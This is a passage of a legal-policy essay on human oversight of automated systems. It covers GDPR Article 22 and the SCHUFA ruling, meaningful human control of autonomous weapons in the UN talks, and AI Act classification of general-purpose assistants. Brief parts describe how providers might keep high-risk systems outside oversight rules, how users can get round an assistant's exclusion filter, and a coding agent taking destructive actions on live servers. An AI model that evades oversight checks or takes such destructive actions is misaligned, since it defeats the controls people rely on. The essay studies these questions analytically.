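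The Wiesbaden court found that low scores nearly always ended in refusals. Because the bank could not see how the score was produced, it was probably fair to infer that the score determined the refusals. This inference gets weaker as scores become more accurate, because a careful officer with separate evidence would also refuse most of the people with low scores.

A better test would be to change the score and see whether the decision changes. If the test included deliberately wrong scores, as AESIA recommends for training, the independent officer would accept about one in ten, while an officer who deferred to the machine would accept nearly all of them. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish a person who forms a judgement independently of the machine from one in the same position who forms it through the machine. A person's value as a check often depends on this difference.

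So the argument holds only if people defer more to a system as it becomes more accurate. There is good reason to expect this, since an officer who has checked fifty scores without finding a mistake has less reason to check the next one, and the bank has less reason to pay for the time. But people may also defer to very poor systems for other reasons. A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed income follows its rule in every case, and Michigan's agency let MIDAS act on fraud findings that were mostly wrong. Article 22 already applies where an organisation follows a bad score without question, so a better score can extend its coverage only where people still hesitate to trust the machine.

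The judgment can also be read more narrowly. The Court was closing a gap that arises when one company has the information and another makes the final decision. A bank that calculates its own scores does both, so the gap does not arise. On this reading, the "draws strongly" test applies only to scores that one company passes to another. In-house decisions are still judged by the older test of whether a person was meaningfully involved.

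In-house systems would not escape Article 22 for that reason, as Uber found. But the choice of test affects the argument from reliance. An officer who reads the whole file, has the power to refuse and nearly always agrees with the software is meaningfully involved under the authorities' guidelines. Under a broad reading of SCHUFA, the same officer might be drawing strongly on the score. A bank with an excellent model can therefore stay outside Article 22 by paying for real reviews if the guidelines govern, but those reviews might not be enough if SCHUFA governs everywhere. The guidelines seem the better test for in-house systems, because they depend on something the bank controls and do not penalise an officer for agreeing with software that is right.

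More capable systems may also produce outputs other than scores, such as memos. A language model could summarise an applicant's circumstances, point out a missing payslip, set out the case for and against the loan and leave the conclusion open. An officer who reads this may exercise more judgement than one who sees only the number 41, which would make the decision less automated. But a persuasive memo can also influence a reader more strongly than a number can. The Court interprets "decision" broadly enough that such a memo could count as one, but its ruling concerned a probability value, and it is far from certain that the ruling extends to memos.

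Wider coverage would not mean stricter duties either. The exceptions and the applicant's rights are the same whether the system is right 60% of the time or 99%. A bank has much better reasons to follow the more accurate system, but they make no difference under Article 22. This is defensible if the rule is meant to protect dignity, since the applicant has the same claim to a hearing in both cases. It is harder to defend if the purpose is to reduce errors. An applicant who uses the right to human intervention also reaches a second person who sees the same impressive score and may defer to it for the same reasons as the first.

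A more modest version of the argument remains. Whether the GDPR's prohibition covers a decision depends on whether people defer to the machine, and more capable systems widen that coverage only to the extent that they lead more people to defer.

### Loosening the rule

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which contained the ban, with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now generally take significant decisions by machine alone. They must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Restrictions like the old ones remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. A British employer could send the 316 rejections at midnight if it had these safeguards in place and a lawful ground for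 using the data, such as its legitimate interests, whereas a French employer would first have to find an exception to the ban.

The British Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The factors that must be considered in applying this definition include how far the decision was reached through profiling. British courts are not bound by the SCHUFA judgment, but they could use this factor to accept a similar argument based on reliance. The consequences would be smaller, because the British rule normally requires safeguards for such decisions and does not ban them. Ministers can also specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, so a government could decide whether the recruiter's involvement counts without waiting for a court.

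In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The article would no longer be worded as a right, but would provide that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban. In *Beyond Simplification*, EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, objects that a prohibition with exceptions would become a permission with conditions.

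The objection to the new opening seems overstated, because "not unless" and "only where" allow exactly the same decisions if the conditions are the same. If anything, the Commission's wording makes it clearer that the limits apply even if nobody objects. It might still encourage companies and judges to treat automation as normal, which is a reasonable concern, but it would not by itself make any decision lawful that is unlawful now.

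The change to the contract exception matters much more. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Our employer would no longer have to explain why it did not hire five recruiters. EDRi expects that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Applicants would keep the right to a human review, but as the earlier example showed, most mistakes go uncorrected if only one wrongly rejected applicant in ten uses that right.

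In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed a first compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, that dropped the proposed weakening of Article 22. A later draft of 21 May, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions but also appears to have kept the looser contract exception. According to its preamble, a company may automate a decision even if a human could take it, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. Judging necessity would then involve comparing automated methods with each other, not with a human decision.

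A later progress note from the Council of the European Union recorded convergence on most of the GDPR provisions. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the European Union, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). This was five months after the May draft, so the wording on Article 22 may have changed again. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament had no position in late October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), but Rudl reports that it should have one in February 2027. The two institutions cannot begin to negotiate a final text until it does.

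Until they agree, Article 22 applies in its original form. Both the Commission's proposal and the May draft keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the SCHUFA test would probably survive the reform. A lender that relied heavily on a score would still come under the rule, but could more easily qualify for the contract exception. A credit agency might also try to rely on that exception, because it refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", and the bank is one.

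## What does "meaningful human control" require?

Data protection authorities use the word "meaningful" to distinguish a person who influences a decision from one who only signs it. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the word is applied to a stronger noun, "control". Governments do not agree on what meaningful human control means, and no arms treaty requires it, but the standard has shaped more than a decade of talks at the United Nations.

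The phrase comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. The organisation is named after the rule in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to review whether new weapons are lawful. In a 2013 paper on British policy, it called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Richard Moyes of Article 36 later used two cases to explain the word "meaningful". He argued that almost everyone would object to a machine that used force without human control, but that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding what is happening, does not meaningfully control the attack either.

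Governments began discussing the subject in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a group of experts to work on it.

### Control or judgment

The Pentagon had already chosen different wording in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. American diplomats have explained at the UN that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the mission and the function, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

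Suppose an army launches forty drones to search 200 square kilometres for six hours and destroy any air-defence radar they find. The officer who launches them chooses the area, the duration and the type of target, but does not know where the radars are or what stands next to them. This can be enough control under the directive if the drones have passed realistic tests and senior officials have approved them before development and again before use in the field. Article 36's standard applies to each attack, so an officer who cannot know that one of the radars stands beside a hospital lacks the control needed to meet it. The army would have to shrink the area, shorten the search or have someone check the target before each strike.

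The American directive is stricter in a different respect, because it mainly governs how the Pentagon develops and approves a weapon, while the campaigners' standard governs what people know and can do when somebody uses it. A soldier who understands a small armed robot, watches it in an empty valley and can stop it at any moment probably has meaningful control over it. The army could still breach the directive if the robot picks its own targets, no exemption applies and nobody sent it for senior review.

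### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control what they do if their actions come from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. From this theory they derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

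Tracking means that the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. If those reasons change, for example because an enemy crew surrenders, the system's behaviour must change too. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine, so a crude weapon can meet this condition if an attentive operator makes up for its limitations.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold them responsible. A commander who was given the manual but didn't read it therefore satisfies the condition, while one who never received a manual may not.

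An air-defence battery near an airport can meet either condition without meeting the other. Its purpose is to destroy incoming missiles and spare civilian aircraft.

In the simple version, the battery fires at anything flying towards the base faster than 700 kilometres an hour, leaving no time for anyone to intervene. The officer who switches it on knows exactly how the rule works and that an airliner can fly that fast, and accepts responsibility. An airliner strays off course and the battery shoots it down. The tracing condition holds, because the officer understood the danger and is plainly to blame. Tracking fails, because the battery would have fired at the plane whether or not it carried passengers.

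The advanced version uses a trained model that combines radar, radio traffic and flight plans. An outside laboratory runs ten thousand trials and finds that the battery holds fire for airliners, medical helicopters and aircraft in distress. But its developers cannot predict how it will act in situations unlike those in the trials, and the army has told the officer only that it works. This battery tracks the relevant reasons, at least in the situations the trials covered. But nobody who designed or uses it understands it well enough for tracing, so if it shoots down an airliner, everyone who might be blamed has a fair excuse.

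The army could fix much of this by teaching the officer what the laboratory found and forbidding use in conditions that it did not test. The battery might then meet both conditions even if it fired without anyone's approval, because neither requires a person to approve each act. Requiring approval would not necessarily help either. An officer who sees only the model's verdict and has two seconds to confirm each shot does not make the system more responsive to reasons or add any understanding. In Baum and Laux's terms, the doctrine requires neither a gate nor a switch, though either can be a way to meet it.

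### When the weapon improves

Greater capability can make one of the two conditions easier to meet and the other harder. A better model may recognise more of what matters, such as a surrender or a civilian vehicle among military ones, but fewer people may understand it well enough to foresee its mistakes.

Knowing when a weapon is likely to fail can matter more than how accurate it is. Suppose an army's old air-defense battery would wrongly fire on 20 of every 1,000 civilian aircraft that come near, all of them with a broken transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity. An officer who knows this can have a person check every aircraft that sends no signal, which would prevent nearly all the errors. A new battery would wrongly fire on only 2 in 1,000, but no one has found a pattern in its errors. On its own it makes a tenth as many errors, but the officer can't tell when to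 step in, so the old battery with an informed officer may be safer.

Tracing requires the officer to know what the battery can do and where it may go wrong, but it does not require anyone to understand the model's inner workings. A pilot can fly an airliner responsibly without being able to read its software. Good testing can supply much of what the officer needs to know. The army can also reduce how much that is by limiting the model's use, since a model that guards one airfield has fewer possible effects than the same model on a drone that roams for a week. The breadth of a system's abilities is therefore probably a bigger problem for tracing than its accuracy.

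The wording of the meaningful human control doctrine stays the same as systems improve, but somebody has to learn more about a system with wider abilities before it can meet the requirement. If nobody can learn enough, the army must restrict the weapon or leave it unused, however well it scores in tests. Article 14 of the AI Act only partly shares this feature.

Whether that is the right answer depends on how much it matters that someone can be held responsible. If the new battery killed fewer passengers than the old one with its informed officer, it would be hard to defend to the passengers a decision to reject it just so that someone could be held responsible. But trials rarely settle in advance how a weapon will perform in war, because an enemy will look for situations that the trials left out, and nobody can say how badly the battery would do in those situations without understanding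 how it works.

### Can anyone test for it?

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that it is vague. Rebecca Crootof observed in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the principle has broad support partly because there is no consensus on what it requires. One government can endorse it thinking that it requires a person to press the fire button, while another thinks that it requires a ban. This vagueness helps diplomats who need a text that everyone can accept, but it is much less useful to a military lawyer who has to approve or reject the forty drones, because the phrase does not settle how much the officer must know, how recent that knowledge must be, or how large an area it must cover.

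A strict reading is also a problem because older, accepted weapons would fail it. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre pointed out in a 2015 primer that people have long used weapons with limited knowledge of what they would hit. Bomber crews in the Second World War, for example, often had only a rough idea of who was below them. If such weapons fail the standard, either much wider reform is needed or the standard is too high.

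*Humanwashing* cites the philosopher Linda Eggert, who argues that the usual understanding of the standard falls short in three areas: compliance with the law, dignity and responsibility. These correspond closely to the three aims of civilian oversight, and control does not obviously achieve any of them. A frightened soldier in full control of a rifle can still break the law, and a victim does not clearly die with more dignity because somebody approved the shot. On responsibility, *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the treaty campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, says that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Even if that is right, control does not guarantee accountability, since an army can decline to investigate an officer who had full control.

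Most attempts to put meaningful human control into practice have broken it into parts. In 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross divided the means of control into limits on the weapon, such as on its targets and operating time, limits on the environment, such as keeping civilians out of the area, and arrangements for people to supervise the weapon and intervene. An inspector can check whether a drone stops searching after six hours, but it is harder to judge whether that limit is short enough to keep human control meaningful.

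Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) turned tracking and tracing into four design properties. A system should have explicit boundaries within which its use is morally acceptable. People and machines should have compatible representations of the task. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, and the system's actions should be linked to people who are aware of their responsibility. These properties could help a design team, but none comes with a threshold for passing. Tracking also depends on a choice about whose reasons count. A commander has reasons to finish a battle quickly, while the people living nearby have reasons to want it fought slowly or somewhere else. Engineers can't measure how well a weapon responds to "the relevant reasons" until somebody has ranked them.

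### The text that states agreed

On 4 September 2026 the CCW expert group adopted, by consensus, a set of elements for a possible future instrument. By then the standard no longer included the word "meaningful". In March, Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, described a draft that proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". By September delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a side event that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

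Paragraph 36 of the draft had made the standard fairly concrete. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a speech the campaigner Bonnie Docherty gave to the group on 1 September, lists the standard's components. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon so that a human could assess legal and ethical compliance. Restrictions would cover scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. Only a human could change the target and mission parameters, and it had to be possible to deactivate the weapon.

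American and Russian diplomats then pushed through heavy cuts at the end of the talks, according to a *Washington Post* investigation. They removed a requirement for humans to review targets that an AI system had selected (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that they also removed requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for ethical considerations. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

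Some of the substance survived. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised the result at a preparatory meeting a week later (transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The text still requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people must exercise them. It also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which comes close to the first half of tracing. At the same meeting, Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted, and Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye had already said that it reads the words as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct human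 control.

The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is the part of the text most relevant to scaling. It covers a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without an operator's intervention. Before the group adopted it, the chair stressed that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, by contrast, is based on purpose. On the chair's account, a drone that can find and attack targets on its own would seem to count even on a mission where its operator approves every shot. There appears to be an exception where personnel have chosen a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, but not where they name a category and the drone finds targets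 that fit it.

The definition concerns only a weapon's potential autonomy, though, not its intelligence. It covers a crude turret that shoots at anything warm, but not a highly intelligent model that only advises an officer on targets.

The draft's definition may still reach further than its drafters intended. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, considers networks in which one sensor spots a target, a separate program validates it, and whichever weapon is best placed fires. The combination can change from one attack to the next, and each component might fall under the definition merely because it can contribute. Such a network would also make tracing difficult, since an officer can hardly study a system in advance if it does not exist until the attack begins. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, nonetheless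 called the definition workable and urged states not to narrow it.

None of this is legally binding. States had another chance to change that in November, at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the conference. One proposal called for states to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter sympathetic to a treaty, reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on 21 November, the conference settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms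 conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

The ordinary laws of war still apply. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Russia and the United States argue that these rules are enough. The rules limit what the forty drones may lawfully do but set no required level of human control over the drones.

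### Washington and the AI companies

American policy is changing too. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, but by late September the government had not published a new version, as 谭 reports. The 2023 directive contains several provisions similar to those cut from the UN text, so American diplomats were removing safeguards that their own military still had to follow, at least until the update.

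A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had raised the same issue in February. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, while accepting that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. This is mostly an objection about tracking, so it gets weaker as models improve, whereas an objection based on tracing might not.

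The terms OpenAI published from its own agreement with the Pentagon bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause may rule out little, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment and avoids the word "control".

### The civilian version

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14 does not require human oversight of them. Ideas about human control have still moved between the military and civilian fields. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their conditions to apply to self-driving cars as well as weapons. The UN side event on the retreat from "meaningful" compared the AI Act with South Korea's framework law on AI, to see how human judgment and control might work in practice.

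Civilian law has adopted the word "meaningful" more than the doctrine of meaningful human control. Britain's data protection law now refers to "meaningful human involvement", but that wording has its own history in data protection, and it is hard to prove that it came from the debate over weapons. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, which resembles half of the tracing condition. Tracing also requires that the person who understands the system be someone who can fairly take the blame, and neither law requires this.

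The refusal of OQ's loan shows what the tracing condition would add. Tracing requires at least one person to both understand the score and be formally responsible for the refusal. SCHUFA had the understanding and the bank had the responsibility, and it is difficult to name anyone at either company who had both.

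## What brings a general-purpose system under the oversight duty?

Article 14 of the AI Act will cover software that scores borrowers such as OQ, because checking people's creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. General-purpose systems are harder to classify because the same language model can assess a loan applicant and plan a holiday, and its developer may never learn of either use.

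Article 6 of the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A system is high-risk if this use makes it part of certain regulated products or matches an entry in Annex III, the list of sensitive uses.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are the fullest official account of how this works. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. They do not seem to be final yet. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still lists them as a draft awaiting formal adoption, and Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since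 only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

### The product route

Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on the safety of products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires a third-party assessment of the product. (Where that law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside body, the manufacturer keeps that choice.)

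In the amendment of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only assist users, add convenience or improve performance do not count. A tiny model that reopens lift doors when it detects an arm could therefore be high-risk, even though a frontier model that chats with the passengers is not.

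### Eight areas, and a closed list

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose matches one of the specific uses listed under that area. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can amend it.

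The list draws fine distinctions in credit scoring. It covers software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness but not software that evaluates only companies, even though reading a company's balance sheet may take a much better model. In its chapter on Annex III, the European Commission adds that evaluating an owner who backs a company loan falls outside the entry, because the company is the main beneficiary. It also excludes scoring the owner of an unincorporated business if the software uses only business data. That second exclusion fits awkwardly with the Commission's statement, in the same paragraph, that sole traders count as natural persons in their commercial activity.

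Paragraph 70 of the draft describes intended purpose as "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system comes under Annex III, so adding a human overseer does not take a system off the list. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an employer that has a recruiter properly review each rejection may take those decisions outside Article 22, but its CV tool remains high-risk under Annex III. The Commission's reading makes sense because Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a provider could otherwise escape that duty by starting to comply with it.

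### Minor tasks and profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that has a listed purpose but plays only a minor part in it. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing school applications by year group.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by making a decision letter clearer.
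- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A program that converts visa documents into searchable text can qualify for the exemption, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" probably cannot, because labeling is a first step in judging the case. Human involvement can matter, but only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. The provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. The system's abilities do not affect whether it is exempt, so a frontier model that only removes duplicate job applications may be exempt even though a crude program that ranks the applicants is not.

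A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, finances or performance at work, so most software that scores or ranks individuals is not exempt. The system that wrote the loan memo discussed earlier is probably not exempt either, because the memo evaluates the applicant's finances. The system would then be high-risk even if the memo fell outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

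One of the Commission's examples is software that checks recruiters by looking for departures from a company's earlier hiring pattern. That could meet the third condition, but the software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the exemption does not apply. An employer that uses software to monitor its human overseers could then have a second high-risk system.

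Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must write down their reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. An authority can later overrule the provider, and penalize it if it finds the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

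### Several agents, one purpose

A provider might try to divide a high-risk job into harmless pieces, but under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission would assess the pieces as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. In Punzi and colleagues' recruitment tool, extracting information from CVs looks like a narrow procedural task on its own, but it would be part of the high-risk system. It should be, because the errors in the earlier example arose when this step garbled two-column CVs.

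The same rule applies to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. If one agent collects applications, another compares them with the vacancy and a third writes to the candidates, they count as one high-risk system when the provider set them up to serve recruitment together. An agent that books a room for interviews afterwards can stay outside that system if it is separable and does not influence the selection. The Court of Justice was worried about the same kind of avoidance in OQ's case.

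The rule works less well when nobody has configured the agents for a listed use. A manager might tell a general office agent to "sort out the warehouse vacancy", and the agent might rank the applicants without being told to. No provider would have described this use in its documents.

### One model in four jobs

Suppose that four companies build products on the same frontier model, and that each describes its product's purpose clearly.

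| Product | Does Article 14 apply? | Reason | With a far weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday planner | No | Planning trips is not a listed use or a safety function | No |
| CV ranking | Yes | Recruitment is a listed use, and ranking applicants is profiling | Yes |
| Consumer credit scoring | Yes | Assessing people's creditworthiness is a listed use, and it involves profiling | Yes |
| Coding agent with access to live servers | Normally no | Writing and running software is not a listed use; the answer changes if the provider intends the agent as a safety component of critical infrastructure | Normally no |

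(The answers assume that the postponed high-risk duties have begun.)

The last column replaces the frontier model with one small enough to run on an old laptop. The planner recommends hotels that have closed, the CV tool overlooks half the qualifications, the credit score barely predicts who will repay, and the coding agent can do little more than correct typing errors. The answers stay the same because the reasons for them don't depend on what the model can do.

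The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A fixed rule that refuses everyone below a certain income probably does not meet this definition, though the GDPR can cover it. The definition sets a lower limit, above which a system's performance does not change how the table applies.

The coding agent has the most freedom to act of the four products. It could delete a shop's order records or take a clinic's booking site offline before anyone had read the command. A stronger model might make fewer such mistakes, but its owner might also let it work for longer and on more servers. Neither change affects the classification, because paragraph 70 makes purpose decisive. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether an engineer approves every command or none.

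The nearest entry in Annex III covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that updates a water company's billing page is not a safety component. If its provider sold it to detect and respond to dangerous pressure in the pipes, it could be one, and Article 14 would then apply.

### Products for every purpose

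The four products in the table were easy to classify because each had a stated purpose. Developers often sell general assistants for writing, research, analysis and any other use the customer chooses. If the provider's description determines a system's intended purpose, a provider might hope to avoid the high-risk rules by keeping that description general.

Paragraph 12 of the draft is meant to prevent this. If a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission would deem the system's intended purpose to include those uses, which makes the system high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the rest of the provider's material contradicts it. For example, a developer cannot rely on terms that forbid recruitment if its website shows an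 HR manager using the system to shortlist candidates.

This paragraph of the draft could bring many general assistants under Article 14, and it is the only place in this part where capability seems to matter. The Commission would apply the rule "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given the system's functionalities and capabilities. For example, a frontier assistant may well be a feasible tool for assessing asylum claims, but a chatbot that can barely summarise a paragraph is not. As assistants improve, more of the uses in Annex III become feasible, and a provider that has excluded no uses will find it harder to argue that it didn't intend any of these.

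The effect has a clear limit, though. A provider can keep even the most capable assistant outside the category by consistently excluding high-risk uses. A weak chatbot might come under the rule if its provider advertised it for every use, since the Commission's words "in particular" leave room for other cases.

The Commission's approach makes sense because a customer who reads that an assistant can handle "any business task" will reasonably take this to include hiring. If vague wording were a defence, a careful provider that named recruitment as a use would have to build in human oversight, while a rival selling the same system with a vaguer description would not.

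The legal basis is less secure. The Act defines intended purpose by the context and conditions that the provider has specified, and it is hard to specify a use without mentioning it. The Act also separates intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it defines as falling outside that purpose. In paragraph 12, the Commission blurs this distinction by using foreseeability to help decide what the intended purpose is. A court might accept that approach for a provider whose advertising shows the listed use but reject it for one that said nothing about the use.

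Taken literally, the paragraph makes the whole assistant high-risk, and the duties in Article 26 apply to anyone who deploys a high-risk system. A travel agency that used an unrestricted assistant only to plan trips would then have to appoint competent overseers for it, even though a holiday planner built on the same model would need none. The Commission presumably does not want this odd result, and the final guidelines could avoid it by tying the duties to the high-risk uses.

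The Commission, which wrote paragraph 12, will directly influence how the rule works for the biggest assistants. Under the July amendment, its AI Office generally has exclusive power to supervise systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The Commission will therefore usually supervise a developer that sells an assistant based on its own model, while a national authority will supervise a firm that builds a CV tool on somebody else's model.

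### Uses that nobody foresaw

The provider must classify its system before putting it on the market. The Commission expects a description that leaves "no ambiguity" about scope and intended use and covers each context of use. That is reasonable for a CV tool, but the developer of a general assistant does not know most of its future uses, because customers will invent them.

Because Annex III is a closed list, a developer can decide which entries to exclude without predicting every other use of its system, such as help with recipes or tax returns. The difficulty is as much commercial as legal, because banks, schools and employers are valuable customers, and a developer that rules out credit scoring, exam marking and recruitment in every brochure gives up sales. It could also offer two products, a general assistant with firm exclusions and a recruitment version with proper oversight features.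 This split may be the most useful result that paragraph 12 could have.

An exclusion is hard to enforce. Suppose an assistant handles 100 million conversations a day, and in one of every 10,000 somebody asks it to rank job applicants. A filter that catches 95% of these requests will block 9,500 a day. If it also wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of the other conversations, it will block about 100,000 of those, many of them perhaps from applicants who wanted help with their own CVs. A recruiter can also get round the filter by removing the names and asking which of three texts best fits a description.

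The Commission asks only that providers describe their limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all their materials. It does not ask in this paragraph for software that refuses the excluded uses. This is understandable, since such a filter might work badly, but it means a developer can exclude recruitment, expect thousands of recruiters to use the assistant anyway, and still have a good argument that its product is not high-risk.

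### When the customer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the Act is supposed to deal with those recruiters. A deployer takes on the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. It also takes on those duties if it makes a system high-risk by changing the system's intended purpose, and this includes general-purpose systems.

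Suppose an employer subscribes to an assistant whose developer has excluded recruitment as a use. The head of HR writes an instruction that makes the assistant score each CV out of 100, and tells the department to use it for every vacancy. The employer has given the assistant a listed purpose and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must now meet Article 14 as well as Article 26, although it did not design the interface and cannot see how the model works.

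In these cases Article 25 normally requires the original provider to supply information, technical access and other help. But this duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer can therefore demand less from a developer that states this exclusion clearly. The law thus allows the situation that troubled the court in OQ's case, where one party has the knowledge and another has the responsibility. This is fair to the developer, because the employer was warned and could have bought a proper recruitment tool, but it does not help the applicants.

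If the developer had excluded no uses, the assistant could have been high-risk from the start under paragraph 12. The developer would then owe the duties of a provider, and the employer would be only a deployer. The employer's obligations therefore depend heavily on sales material that it did not write and may not have read. If paragraph 12 covered nearly every general assistant, this part of Article 25 would also apply in far fewer cases, which is another reason to doubt the widest reading.

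It is unclear how much a deployer must do to change a system's purpose. A standing instruction for the whole department probably suffices. A single manager who pastes thirty CVs into a chat window has used the assistant for recruitment, but it seems a stretch to say that the manager has given the product a new purpose and made the company its provider. But if the purpose has not changed, the assistant never becomes high-risk, and the AI Act does not require anyone to ensure human oversight of the ranking. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which are meant to clarify when each of its conditions applies.

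Better models make this question more pressing, even though Article 25 does not mention capability. An employer that wanted to rank CVs by machine once had to buy a specialised product or pay somebody to build one, and the supplier would have had reason to consider the rules. Now the employer can simply describe the task to a capable assistant in a paragraph of plain English. More employers are therefore likely to become providers without realising it, and an authority looking for them will find no product on sale and probably no entry in the EU database.

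## What do capability-based rules require instead?

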